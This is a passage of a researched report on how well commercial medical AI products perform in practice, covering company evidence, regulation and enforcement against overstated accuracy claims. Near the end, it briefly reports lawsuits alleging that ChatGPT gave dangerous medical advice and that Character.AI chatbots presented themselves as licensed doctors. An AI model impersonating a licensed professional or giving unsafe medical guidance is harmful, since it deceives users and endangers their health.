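Other studies also suggest modest savings. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes a randomized trial in which clinicians started using a scribe at different times, and documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a non-randomized comparison of 8,581 clinicians, in which the 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation in an eight-hour day. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, either figure is about a minute per patient. Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* covers an earlier study of DAX, funded by Wake Forest University Health Sciences, in which only heavy users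 saved much time, about 7% of their documentation hours.

Saving a minute per patient may still be worth paying for, especially if doctors feel less worn out. But a hospital that budgets for five minutes will save less than it planned.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The accuracy of Google's software for diabetic eye disease was already well established when Google tried it in Thai clinics. Nurses there normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The software could give a result in ten minutes.

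Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the problems there. Google had set the software to reject photographs below a certain quality, a cautious setting that works well with good images. Nurses working quickly in poorly lit rooms often couldn't take such images, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software also ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections kept patients waiting. An accuracy test on stored photographs would not have revealed these problems.

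Google published these findings itself, which deserves some credit, and then ran a larger study. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues used the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, with retina specialists checking every image. For disease that threatened sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and the specialists 84.8%. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%.

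The company's accuracy claim therefore held up in working clinics, though Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study and several Google employees worked on it. The study excluded patients whose eyes nurses couldn't photograph, so it left out part of the problem that Beede and colleagues had described. It also had no comparison group screened without the software, so it can't show whether the software helped more people keep their sight. Almost a third of the patients (2,412) were referred because of disease, poor vision or an unreadable photograph, and the benefit depended on their follow-up care. Google says the software has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

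### Why accurate advice may not help patients

Clinicians can ignore good advice. In the Penda trial, the panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice unjustified 72% of the time. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the 2025 study after the software had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts, because they did not always appear at that stage.

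Ignoring an alert can also be reasonable. The panel judged 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time. One of them led her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. One such case can matter more than hundreds of corrected notes. But it hardly changes an average over thousands of patients, and a 14-day follow-up might miss it.

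Many errors are also harmless. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the Birmingham announcement that much of primary care deals with illnesses that go away by themselves. If an officer calls a viral throat infection bacterial and prescribes an antibiotic, the record contains two errors, but the patient recovers anyway. Correcting them saves money and may slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but it doesn't count as a treatment success for that patient.

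Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after officers gave them inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after they received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because people who expect a drug are more satisfied when they get one. The trial counted returning with unresolved symptoms as treatment failure. A tool that discourages unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead some patients to return to a clinic and raise the measured failure rate, even when its advice was correct.

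Sometimes care is already good enough that AI has little to add. Penda had introduced a simpler, rule-based reminder system in 2019 and 2020, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, so the officers GPT-4o checked already had help. The American hospital that tested alerts for brain bleeds had even less to gain. In Sweden, by contrast, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that appeared within two years, so AI had much more to add.

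A chatbot's advice also depends on what people tell it. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did worse than a Google search when volunteers described the problems to them.

Finally, patients benefit only if every step after screening works. Suppose 100 people in a Thai district have sight-threatening disease. At the measured sensitivities, specialists would flag about 85 of them and the software about 91. If half of those flagged reach an eye hospital and four in five of those are treated in time, the software's six extra detections would result in two or three more people being treated in time. Raising attendance from 50% to 60% would add about seven, even if specialists continued to read the photographs. A ten-minute result might raise attendance by letting a nurse book the appointment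 while the patient is still in the clinic, but the Thai accuracy figures can't show whether it did.

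## Surveys across many products

Most medical AI products never get the outside attention that Epic's sepsis model, Google's eye software and Transpara have had. Researchers chose those products because hospitals used them widely, their makers had published striking results, or someone already had doubts, so even fair tests of them don't show how an ordinary product performs. Surveys that start from a regulator's list or a systematic search of journals give a better idea, although many count studies and don't measure accuracy.

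### Devices authorized in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorized. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every device authorized up to December 5, 2025, and linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. In three cases, the trial's main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 of the trials enrolled no more than 500 people. By September 2026, the list had passed 1,600 devices, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

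The figure of three depends heavily on how the researchers matched devices to trials. They used a program to search each device's summary page on the FDA website for a registration number from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of trials. They then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for those numbers. They also searched PubMed for device and company names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

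A company submits its summary when it applies for authorization, so the summary cannot mention a trial planned later. The FDA first cleared Transpara in 2018, and the Swedish MASAI trial of it began in 2021. The program could have found that trial only if the summary for a later version cited it. The PubMed search might also have missed it, because none of the search terms describes a cancer that appears between screenings. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early MASAI report in their introduction. They acknowledge that they couldn't read every summary page and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

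The title's count of three is therefore a minimum, but even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 2% of authorized devices would have had such a trial.

Two earlier counts used looser definitions and found much more evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, describes a study in which 505 of 903 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Another study, described by MedTech Dive, found validation data for 292 devices, of which 148 had a prospective test, meaning one in patient care or on data collected after the study began, and 22 had a randomized trial. Those 148 devices came from an earlier and shorter FDA list, yet they number more than four times the 34 with linked trials. The registry search evidently missed a lot of testing, though much of it measured accuracy rather than patients' health.

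It is also unclear how many of the 1,357 devices should have had a patient outcome trial. The FDA's list includes scanners that use AI in image processing and programs that measure organ size, and few people would ask for a mortality trial of either. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or by how far they act without a doctor. They also did not compare them with devices without AI, most of which also reach the American market by showing that they are equivalent to something already on sale.

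The list leaves out some of the products people worry about most. Abulibdeh and colleagues' examples of failure include Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Neither had FDA clearance, although they describe Watson as cleared.

### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database to see whether untested devices were recalled more often than tested ones. By November 2024, companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can mean a correction as well as a withdrawal.

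Devices whose FDA summary reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of those without it were.

These are associations, and the adjustments were limited. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, for whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020, and for each of the two factors when estimating the other. They did not adjust for how many units of a device were in use. Public companies made 53% of the devices but 98.7% of the recalled units, so their products were probably in far more hospitals, with far more people to notice a fault. Large companies are also likely to have more staff to log and report complaints.

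Hardware faults could create a link between missing validation and recalls. Physical and biochemical hazards caused 27 of the 182 recalls, and software that only reads images can't cause either. Suppose a company adds an AI feature to a scanner, gets it cleared on engineering tests alone, and later recalls it for a faulty part. The device counts as both unvalidated and recalled, but a clinical study of the AI would not have prevented the recall. Adjusting for specialty does not fix this, because scanners and image-reading software both belong to radiology. Still, 109 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical test might catch, so hardware is unlikely to explain the whole link.

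Some companies may also have validated a device without reporting it in the summary. Others may have been careless about both testing and manufacturing, in which case requiring a trial would reduce recalls by less than the odds ratio suggests.

Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for devices cleared by the same route generally. Part of that difference may be because many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years, which left little time for late recalls.

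Recalls are a poor guide to whether a company's accuracy figure was right. A product's AUROC can be well below the advertised figure for years without a recall, because someone would first have to measure it.

### Loss of accuracy at new sites

Reviews of external validations measure typical performance more directly. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the performance of 86 algorithms on their developers' data and on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The typical loss was therefore about 0.05. If an AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the share of pairs that the system ranks wrongly rises by half, from 10% to 15%. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted the size of the loss.

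Their search ended in April 2021, but newer reviews point to losses of similar size. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, covers seven models with results on both their development data and later or outside patients.

| Kidney injury model | AUROC on development data | AUROC on later or outside patients |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.86 and 0.84 |
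| Huang, 2023 | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Zhang Y, 2025 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Zhang C, 2025 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Yu, 2025 | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Hourani, 2026 | 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.82 |
| Tang, 2026 | 0.72 | 0.58 and 0.80 |

Taking the middle of each range, the median loss is again about 0.05. The review's text describes a small group of children in the Zhang C study as the only case where outside results were better, but one of Tang's two outside results was also higher. The two models with the highest starting figures lost the most, about 0.10 each, as one would expect if developers pick the version that scores best on their own data. Another model in the review has an AUROC of 0.993 but no outside test. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that the loss in intensive care was often between 0.05 and 0.1, and that only a third of the studies had tested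 their models on outside data.

The loss also depends on the type of input. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. Another model's accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages missing from its training data. A model that reads brain scans was 96.4% accurate on its own data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu, India. Brain anatomy presumably varies less from place to place than speech does.

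Some reviews found no loss. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, an eye cancer review, the three externally tested models did about as well or better on outside patients. One model's score rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because the cancer developed at a different rate in the second group. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*, a review on a bowel disease, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.83 on internal data and 0.87 on external. But only 6 of its 30 studies tested the same model both ways, so the pooled figures mostly describe different models and can't show that accuracy rises at new sites.

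It is unclear whether the gap between internal and external results is shrinking. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports that internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones drifted down. Newer models may fit their own data more closely, or newer external tests may be harder. The external trend is based on only 16 validation sets.

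External validation data can also resemble the data used to develop a model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that 27 of 75 studies included external validation. Several of these developed a model on one public database and tested it on another, usually using MIMIC, from a single Boston hospital, and eICU, from many American intensive care units. Both databases are American, so a model that works on both may still fail in other countries.

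Most of these reviews cover published research models, whether or not anyone sells them. The loss isn't a direct correction for a company's figure, because the company may already have measured that figure on outside patients. Among Epic's models, the shortfall ranged from almost nothing to 0.15.

### Products sold in Europe

European law requires clinical evidence before a company can sell a medical AI product, but that evidence is not public, so buyers have to rely on journals. Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 radiology AI products on the European market in March 2023, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020.

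Much of that improvement came from new papers on older products. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Judging from the published percentages, only about half of the newer products had a paper. Hospitals can therefore often buy a product well before anyone has published a study of it.

The content of the papers changed less than their number. About a quarter of them went beyond accuracy to examine effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs, almost the same as in 2020. Prospective studies fell from 19% to 16% of papers and independent ones from 49% to 45%, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The 45% is a share of papers, and one popular product can account for many independent papers while its competitors have none, so a hospital can't read the figure as the chance that an outsider has checked the product it wants to buy.

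*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), a narrower survey, found the same share of independent studies. It covered 16 products on sale in January 2025 that detect nodules, small spots on the lung that may be early cancer. Of 60 studies, 27 (45%) were independent of the vendor, four tested the software prospectively and none measured patient outcomes. Six of the products had no peer-reviewed study. Only 24 studies used scans from people attending lung screening, who are generally healthier than hospital patients and have fewer large tumors. Rules Germany adopted in 2024 nevertheless require computer-assisted detection for every lung screening scan.

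The shortage of evidence from practice extends beyond radiology. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications, selected partly by filtering more than 27,000 records to favor those that mentioned things like prospective trials, deployment or costs. Even among these, only 13 (4.7%) measured effects on workflow or the process of care, and four contained a formal economic evaluation.

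### Company funding and study results

A test on outside patients may still not be independent of the company that makes the tool. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* covers 31 studies with external validation that named the tool or its developer. In 16 of them, the researchers declared a conflict of interest involving the software or its maker, and the maker had funded nine.

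*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compares company-funded studies with others for one type of product, software that finds broken bones on X-rays. The table gives the pooled results for the software working alone.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Company-funded studies (4) | 94% | 86% |
| Other studies (11) | 89% | 90% |

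Husarek and colleagues interpret the higher sensitivity in the company-funded studies as a possible sign of bias, but specificity in those studies was lower by almost as much. Among 100 people with a fracture and 100 without, the software would classify 180 correctly according to the company-funded studies and 179 according to the others. The confidence intervals overlap, and they did not test whether the differences were significant.

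The choice of reference standard may explain the lower sensitivity in the independent studies. Two of them checked the software against CT scans or CT reports, which reveal fractures that X-rays don't show, and found sensitivities of 42% for chest X-rays and 72% for hands and wrists, the lowest of any study. The company-funded studies all took their correct answers from X-rays. An easier reference standard makes a product look better without anyone misreporting a number, so funding may still have affected the results through study design.

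The line between company-funded and independent studies is also blurry. One study from each group lists 300 young patients with the same average age, the same sex ratio and 150 fractures, so the two almost certainly used the same images. Husarek and colleagues sorted the studies by funding, which doesn't capture other ties between researchers and companies. They also cite a figure of 6% for the share of AI product studies that are independent, compared with the 45% for European radiology. A gap this large must come from different definitions or different sets of studies.

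Company tests can also produce higher figures because they measure how a tool performs with expert users. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review on fungal infections, this happens when developers prepare the specimens, run the instrument and interpret the output themselves. More errors occur when ordinary staff take over, as happened when Thai nurses had to photograph eyes in poorly lit rooms. The developers' published figures could therefore be accurate but unattainable in a clinic.

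There is much more evidence on sponsorship in medical research generally. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of 75 studies that compared industry-funded research with other research. Industry-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favorable, about 67% of the industry-funded ones would be.

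A small recent study found a similar pattern. In *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, 10 of 15 industry trials had a statistically significant result, compared with 15 of 35 trials initiated by researchers. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. Companies may also do better because they drop weak treatments before the trial stage, which is not bias.

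A similar effect in medical AI could begin when a company decides which products to study, which patients to include and what to count as a correct answer. The fracture results suggest that it might not show up as a higher overall accuracy score.

### Which products outsiders test

Independent studies also have selection problems. Researchers outside the companies mostly test popular products, partly because their hospitals have them. Nine of the 15 studies of fracture software working alone tested the same product, BoneView. For two other products, OsteoDetect and RBfracture, only the developers had published any tests. An average over published studies therefore mostly reflects BoneView's performance and gives almost no information about its smaller competitors.

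Researchers also have a reason to test products they already doubt. Suppose that 20 of 100 products fall well short of their makers' claims. If outsiders test half of those 20 and a tenth of the other 80, they would publish 10 disappointing results and 8 reassuring ones. More than half of the tested products would fall short, compared with a fifth of all products.

Failures probably also make better papers, and researchers keep citing them. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues quoted the 67% miss rate from 2021 for Epic's first sepsis model but did not mention the better model Epic released in 2022.

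Other pressures hide bad results. Many older drug and device trial agreements between companies and universities let the company review or block a manuscript, and a hospital may not want to announce that it bought a poor product. In the example above, if half of the disappointing results never appeared, readers would see 5 of them alongside the 8 reassuring ones. The share that looks overstated would fall from 56% to 38%, which is closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancel out. Nobody knows the real size of either effect, so researchers can't confidently correct for them.

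The lung survey counted papers on earlier versions of a product as evidence for the one now on sale, and most outside studies of Epic's models tested the first generation. As with chatbots, an older version's results can be better or worse than the current product's.

Of the 100 radiology products in the 2020 European survey, 13 had left the market or the product register by 2023, and Antonissen and colleagues removed 19 papers on discontinued products from their totals. If weak products were more likely to fail commercially, the ones still on sale would look better than the full group hospitals could buy in 2020.

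## What regulators and health systems require of company evidence

Few AI devices have had a trial that measured patients' health, partly because regulators and health systems rarely ask for one. They don't require an independent test either. A company can get a product cleared in the United States, certified in Europe, recommended for early use in Britain's National Health Service and installed in a hospital using only its own evidence. These bodies differ mainly in who reads that evidence and what they can do if it later turns out to be wrong.

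| Decision | Where the company's claim enters | If later evidence contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Submission comparing the device with an older one | Clearance stands unless FDA or the company acts, usually through a recall |
| Decision support outside FDA review | Sales material and product documents | Only advertising and consumer protection law applies |
| EU certification | Clinical evaluation written by the company | Company must update the evaluation; its certifier can suspend the certificate |
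| NICE conditional recommendation | Company submission, read alongside published studies | NICE can change or withdraw the recommendation |
| Medicare coverage with evidence development | Request for coverage | Medicare can narrow or end coverage |
| Hospital AI committee | Answers to the hospital's purchasing questions | Hospital can retune the software or switch it off |

### Clearance by the FDA

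Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means the new product has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. If it works differently, the company also has to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) advises clinicians to treat clearance as a minimum standard, because the company doesn't have to prove that patients benefit.

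Small losses in performance can add up when the FDA judges each new device by comparing it with an earlier one. If reviewers accept five successive products, each two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth will be ten points less sensitive than the original device. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as the reference for a new one.

FDA can require stronger evidence for some types of device. IDx-DR, the eye-screening software it authorized in 2018, had no older equivalent, so FDA relied on a trial of 900 patients in primary care clinics. The company paid for the trial, but a reading center at the University of Wisconsin supplied the reference diagnoses. FDA then required clinical testing for later devices of the same type, which is why EyeArt also had a trial before its clearance. Showing equivalence to an older device can therefore require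 clinical testing, but FDA has to decide this for each type of device.

FDA clearance does not expire. Companies must report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone, and FDA can order a recall if serious harm is likely. A hospital study that finds a lower AUROC than the company advertised would not normally lead to a report or a recall order.

### Software that escapes review

Some software never goes to FDA because Congress decided in 2016 that decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

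In FDA's examples, regulation depends heavily on timing. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts risk over the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. By that logic, a sepsis alert looks like a device too, but Epic sold its first sepsis model without clearance.

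For software that meets the criteria, FDA recommends that the company describe its data and validation results in plain language, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their patients. Companies don't have to follow this advice. FDA also mentions "independent development and validation datasets" as good practice, which means that the company keeps the two datasets separate and doesn't require an outsider to be involved.

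FDA loosened its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that the 2022 version went further than the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A day after announcing this change, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. That document had advised companies to have someone outside the development team review the evidence for higher-risk software, so its withdrawal removed one of the few official statements in favor of independent review. The decision support guidance reissued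 on January 29 still lists the withdrawn document among the policies FDA intends to be consistent with.

Under FDA's interpretation of the law, software that advises patients is a device, but how a product is regulated depends heavily on what the company says it is for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The Mount Sinai researchers tested its advice on how soon to seek care, which many users would ask about.

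FDA has not settled how it will regulate medical devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments. FDA's agenda for new guidance lists the final version of its advice on managing AI devices over their lifetime on the lower-priority "B-list".

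### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a company has to write a clinical evaluation that combines published studies with its own data. For most diagnostic software, a notified body checks this evaluation. Notified bodies are organizations, often private firms, that national governments have authorized to certify devices. The notified body reviews the company's evidence but doesn't run its own test of the software on patients. The company chooses and pays the notified body. Companies can rely on studies of an equivalent device here too, but they need enough access to that device's data to justify the comparison.

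On paper, Europe has stricter rules than America on evidence gathered after a device goes on sale. A company must keep collecting clinical data and updating its evaluation for as long as it sells the device. The notified body can suspend the device's certificate, and national authorities can order it off the market. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also bans misleading performance claims in advertising. But companies must publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so outsiders rarely have a company figure to compare with their own results.

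The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to state the accuracy of high-risk systems in the instructions for use. Companies will measure that accuracy themselves, and the notified body that certifies the device will check compliance with both the AI Act and EU medical device law. Medical devices were due to come under these rules in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to a year more. The requirement should make company figures easier to find and compare with outside ones, which would be useful even without an independent test.

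In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, decides whether a product may be sold, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on whether to use it. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in October 2026. NICE's approach is more developed. In its early value assessments, an academic group reviews the company's submission and the published studies, and NICE can recommend the product on condition that the missing evidence follows.

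In January 2025, NICE gave this kind of recommendation to four products that look for fractures on X-rays: BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert. A review published the year before had found no tests of RBfracture except its developer's. The companies must confirm every year that they are collecting the evidence NICE listed as missing, or NICE can withdraw the recommendation. The new studies need not be independent, but this gives the companies a reason to finish them, which FDA clearance usually does not.

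### American payers and hospitals

Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, has a similar arrangement called coverage with evidence development. It pays for a promising treatment only when patients receive it within an approved study, and it expects the results to be made public. The best-known use is for heart valves that doctors replace through a catheter. The arrangement has played little part in AI software so far, partly because Medicare pays separately for only a few AI products, such as programs that read eye photographs without a doctor. Hospitals buy most of the rest from their own budgets, so there is often no insurance decision to attach a condition to.

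This leaves the hospital's own committee as the main check on many products. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They advised hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, including for bias, to check that it suits local patients, and to monitor it after installation. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can accept a vendor's figures without losing its accreditation.

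A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required developers of certified record systems, such as Epic, to tell customers certain facts about their predictive models, including who, if anyone, had tested them on outside data. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement, calling it a burden on developers. Hospital committees need this information to judge a company's reported results, and a company that already has it could disclose it with little effort.

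### Enforcement against inflated claims

Companies can still face legal trouble for advertising accuracy they can't support. The best-known case concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patient records and drafts notes for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, the same figure, meaning that its software almost never made up something dangerous.

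According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces checked its software by having a second AI examine a random selection of summaries and flag any that might contain a severe error. A doctor then reviewed the flagged summaries. The measured rate of severe errors therefore leaves out any that the second AI missed. If it missed two in every three, the true rate would be three times the measured one. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in 100,000, a company would also need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

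Texas's attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His office called the company's advertised error rates "likely inaccurate" but did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said, fairly, that the industry had no standard for classifying such errors. *New Sheriff in Town?* (Darch, 2026) calls the case the most significant state action on AI so far and explains that the state accused Pieces of advertising the rates without enough evidence. A lack of evidence is easier to prove than the true error rate, which nobody outside the company had measured.

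Pieces paid no penalty, although the law allowed up to $10,000 per violation. For five years it must disclose what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculated them. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, it can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metrics. It must also warn customers about known risks, disclose any payments to people who endorse its products, and answer the state's requests for information within 30 business days. An outside audit comes close to an independent test, but Pieces can avoid one by explaining its own method.

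Two months earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, had acted against a smaller company, HeHealth. Its Calmara app examined photographs of a sexual partner's genitals for signs of infection, and the company advertised up to 94.4% accuracy for more than ten conditions. FTC staff objected that HeHealth had trained and assessed the system on only four infections (FTC, 2024). Some of the images came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, and four of the main study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were paid consultants. The company withdrew the app and offered refunds, and the FTC closed the case without a fine.

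Later federal cases have mostly concerned other kinds of product. DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, none about medical software. The most relevant is against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC's final order forbids the company from advertising accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

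In a 2026 case, the FTC challenged the makers of TruHeight, a food supplement sold to help children grow taller. They had relied on one company-sponsored study, which followed 32 participants for six months without proper randomization. The FTC said that the study had substantial flaws and did not support the claims. But in a footnote quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*, it declined to say whether a single company-sponsored study could ever be enough.

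States have since sued chatbot companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Pennsylvania has sued the maker of Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly present themselves as licensed doctors, WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports. Both cases are undecided, and they concern safety and professional licensing more than published accuracy figures.

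None of these actions has yet led to a fine for overstating the accuracy of medical software. That could change under Texas's newer AI law, which allows penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix. But Darch notes that states had not enforced their new health AI laws by June 2026, and that a federal task force is meant to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Proposals for better evidence

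Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted the trials linked to 1,357 authorized devices, want the FDA to adopt staged testing like that used for drugs. As epocrates summarizes the plan, a company would test its product on representative past records before clearance and in working clinics around the time of clearance. Multicenter trials measuring patient outcomes would follow. This order makes sense because each stage costs more than the one before, and a product that fails early need not go further.

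The last stage is the weak point because once a product is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might go badly. Drug regulation has had this problem for decades. FDA approves some drugs early based on a surrogate outcome, and companies have often been slow to finish the trials meant to confirm the benefit. In 2022 Congress let FDA require that such a trial be under way before approval. A staged system for AI would need something similar, such as a clearance that lapses if the company doesn't report the trial's results on time.

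Shared testing laboratories would take over the earlier stages from companies. In 2024 Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues proposed a national network of them in *JAMA*, and the Coalition for Health AI took up the idea. A laboratory could run the kind of side-by-side test that researchers in London ran on eye-screening software, and repeat it for each new version of a product. Critics objected that the likely hosts were large academic hospitals that build AI themselves, and that technology companies had a say in the coalition.

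Public test sets cost less than a laboratory that tests on secret cases, and no one has to trust the laboratory, but developers can train on the public cases.

Contract terms need no new law or institution, so they are probably the quickest of the four options to put in place. A hospital could insist on the right to publish its results, advance notice of each new version, and the right to end the contract if the software performs far worse on local patients than advertised. These terms would not produce any tests by themselves, and a small hospital has little power to bargain with a company like Epic. But large health systems do, and the right to publish would let other hospitals use evidence from the monitoring that the Joint Commission already recommends.

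Hospitals also build their own models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The case for outside testing applies to them too, because a hospital that tests its own model is in the same position as a vendor that tests its own product.

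### Who would pay

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines who should run and fund independent tests of AI in law, where companies sell research and drafting tools with very little public evidence. It found that the institutions with money and access have conflicts of interest, while those without conflicts tend to lack money or expertise.

Vendors can afford to run tests, but they can choose easy tasks, favorable samples and averages that make their results look better. One academic study found that a Thomson Reuters legal research tool made things up in 33% of the study's test questions. The company replied that its own testing had found an error rate of 10%, which it had not published before, and outsiders can't tell whether easier questions explain the difference. The dispute over Epic's first sepsis model was similar, except that Epic's critics could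 see the records.

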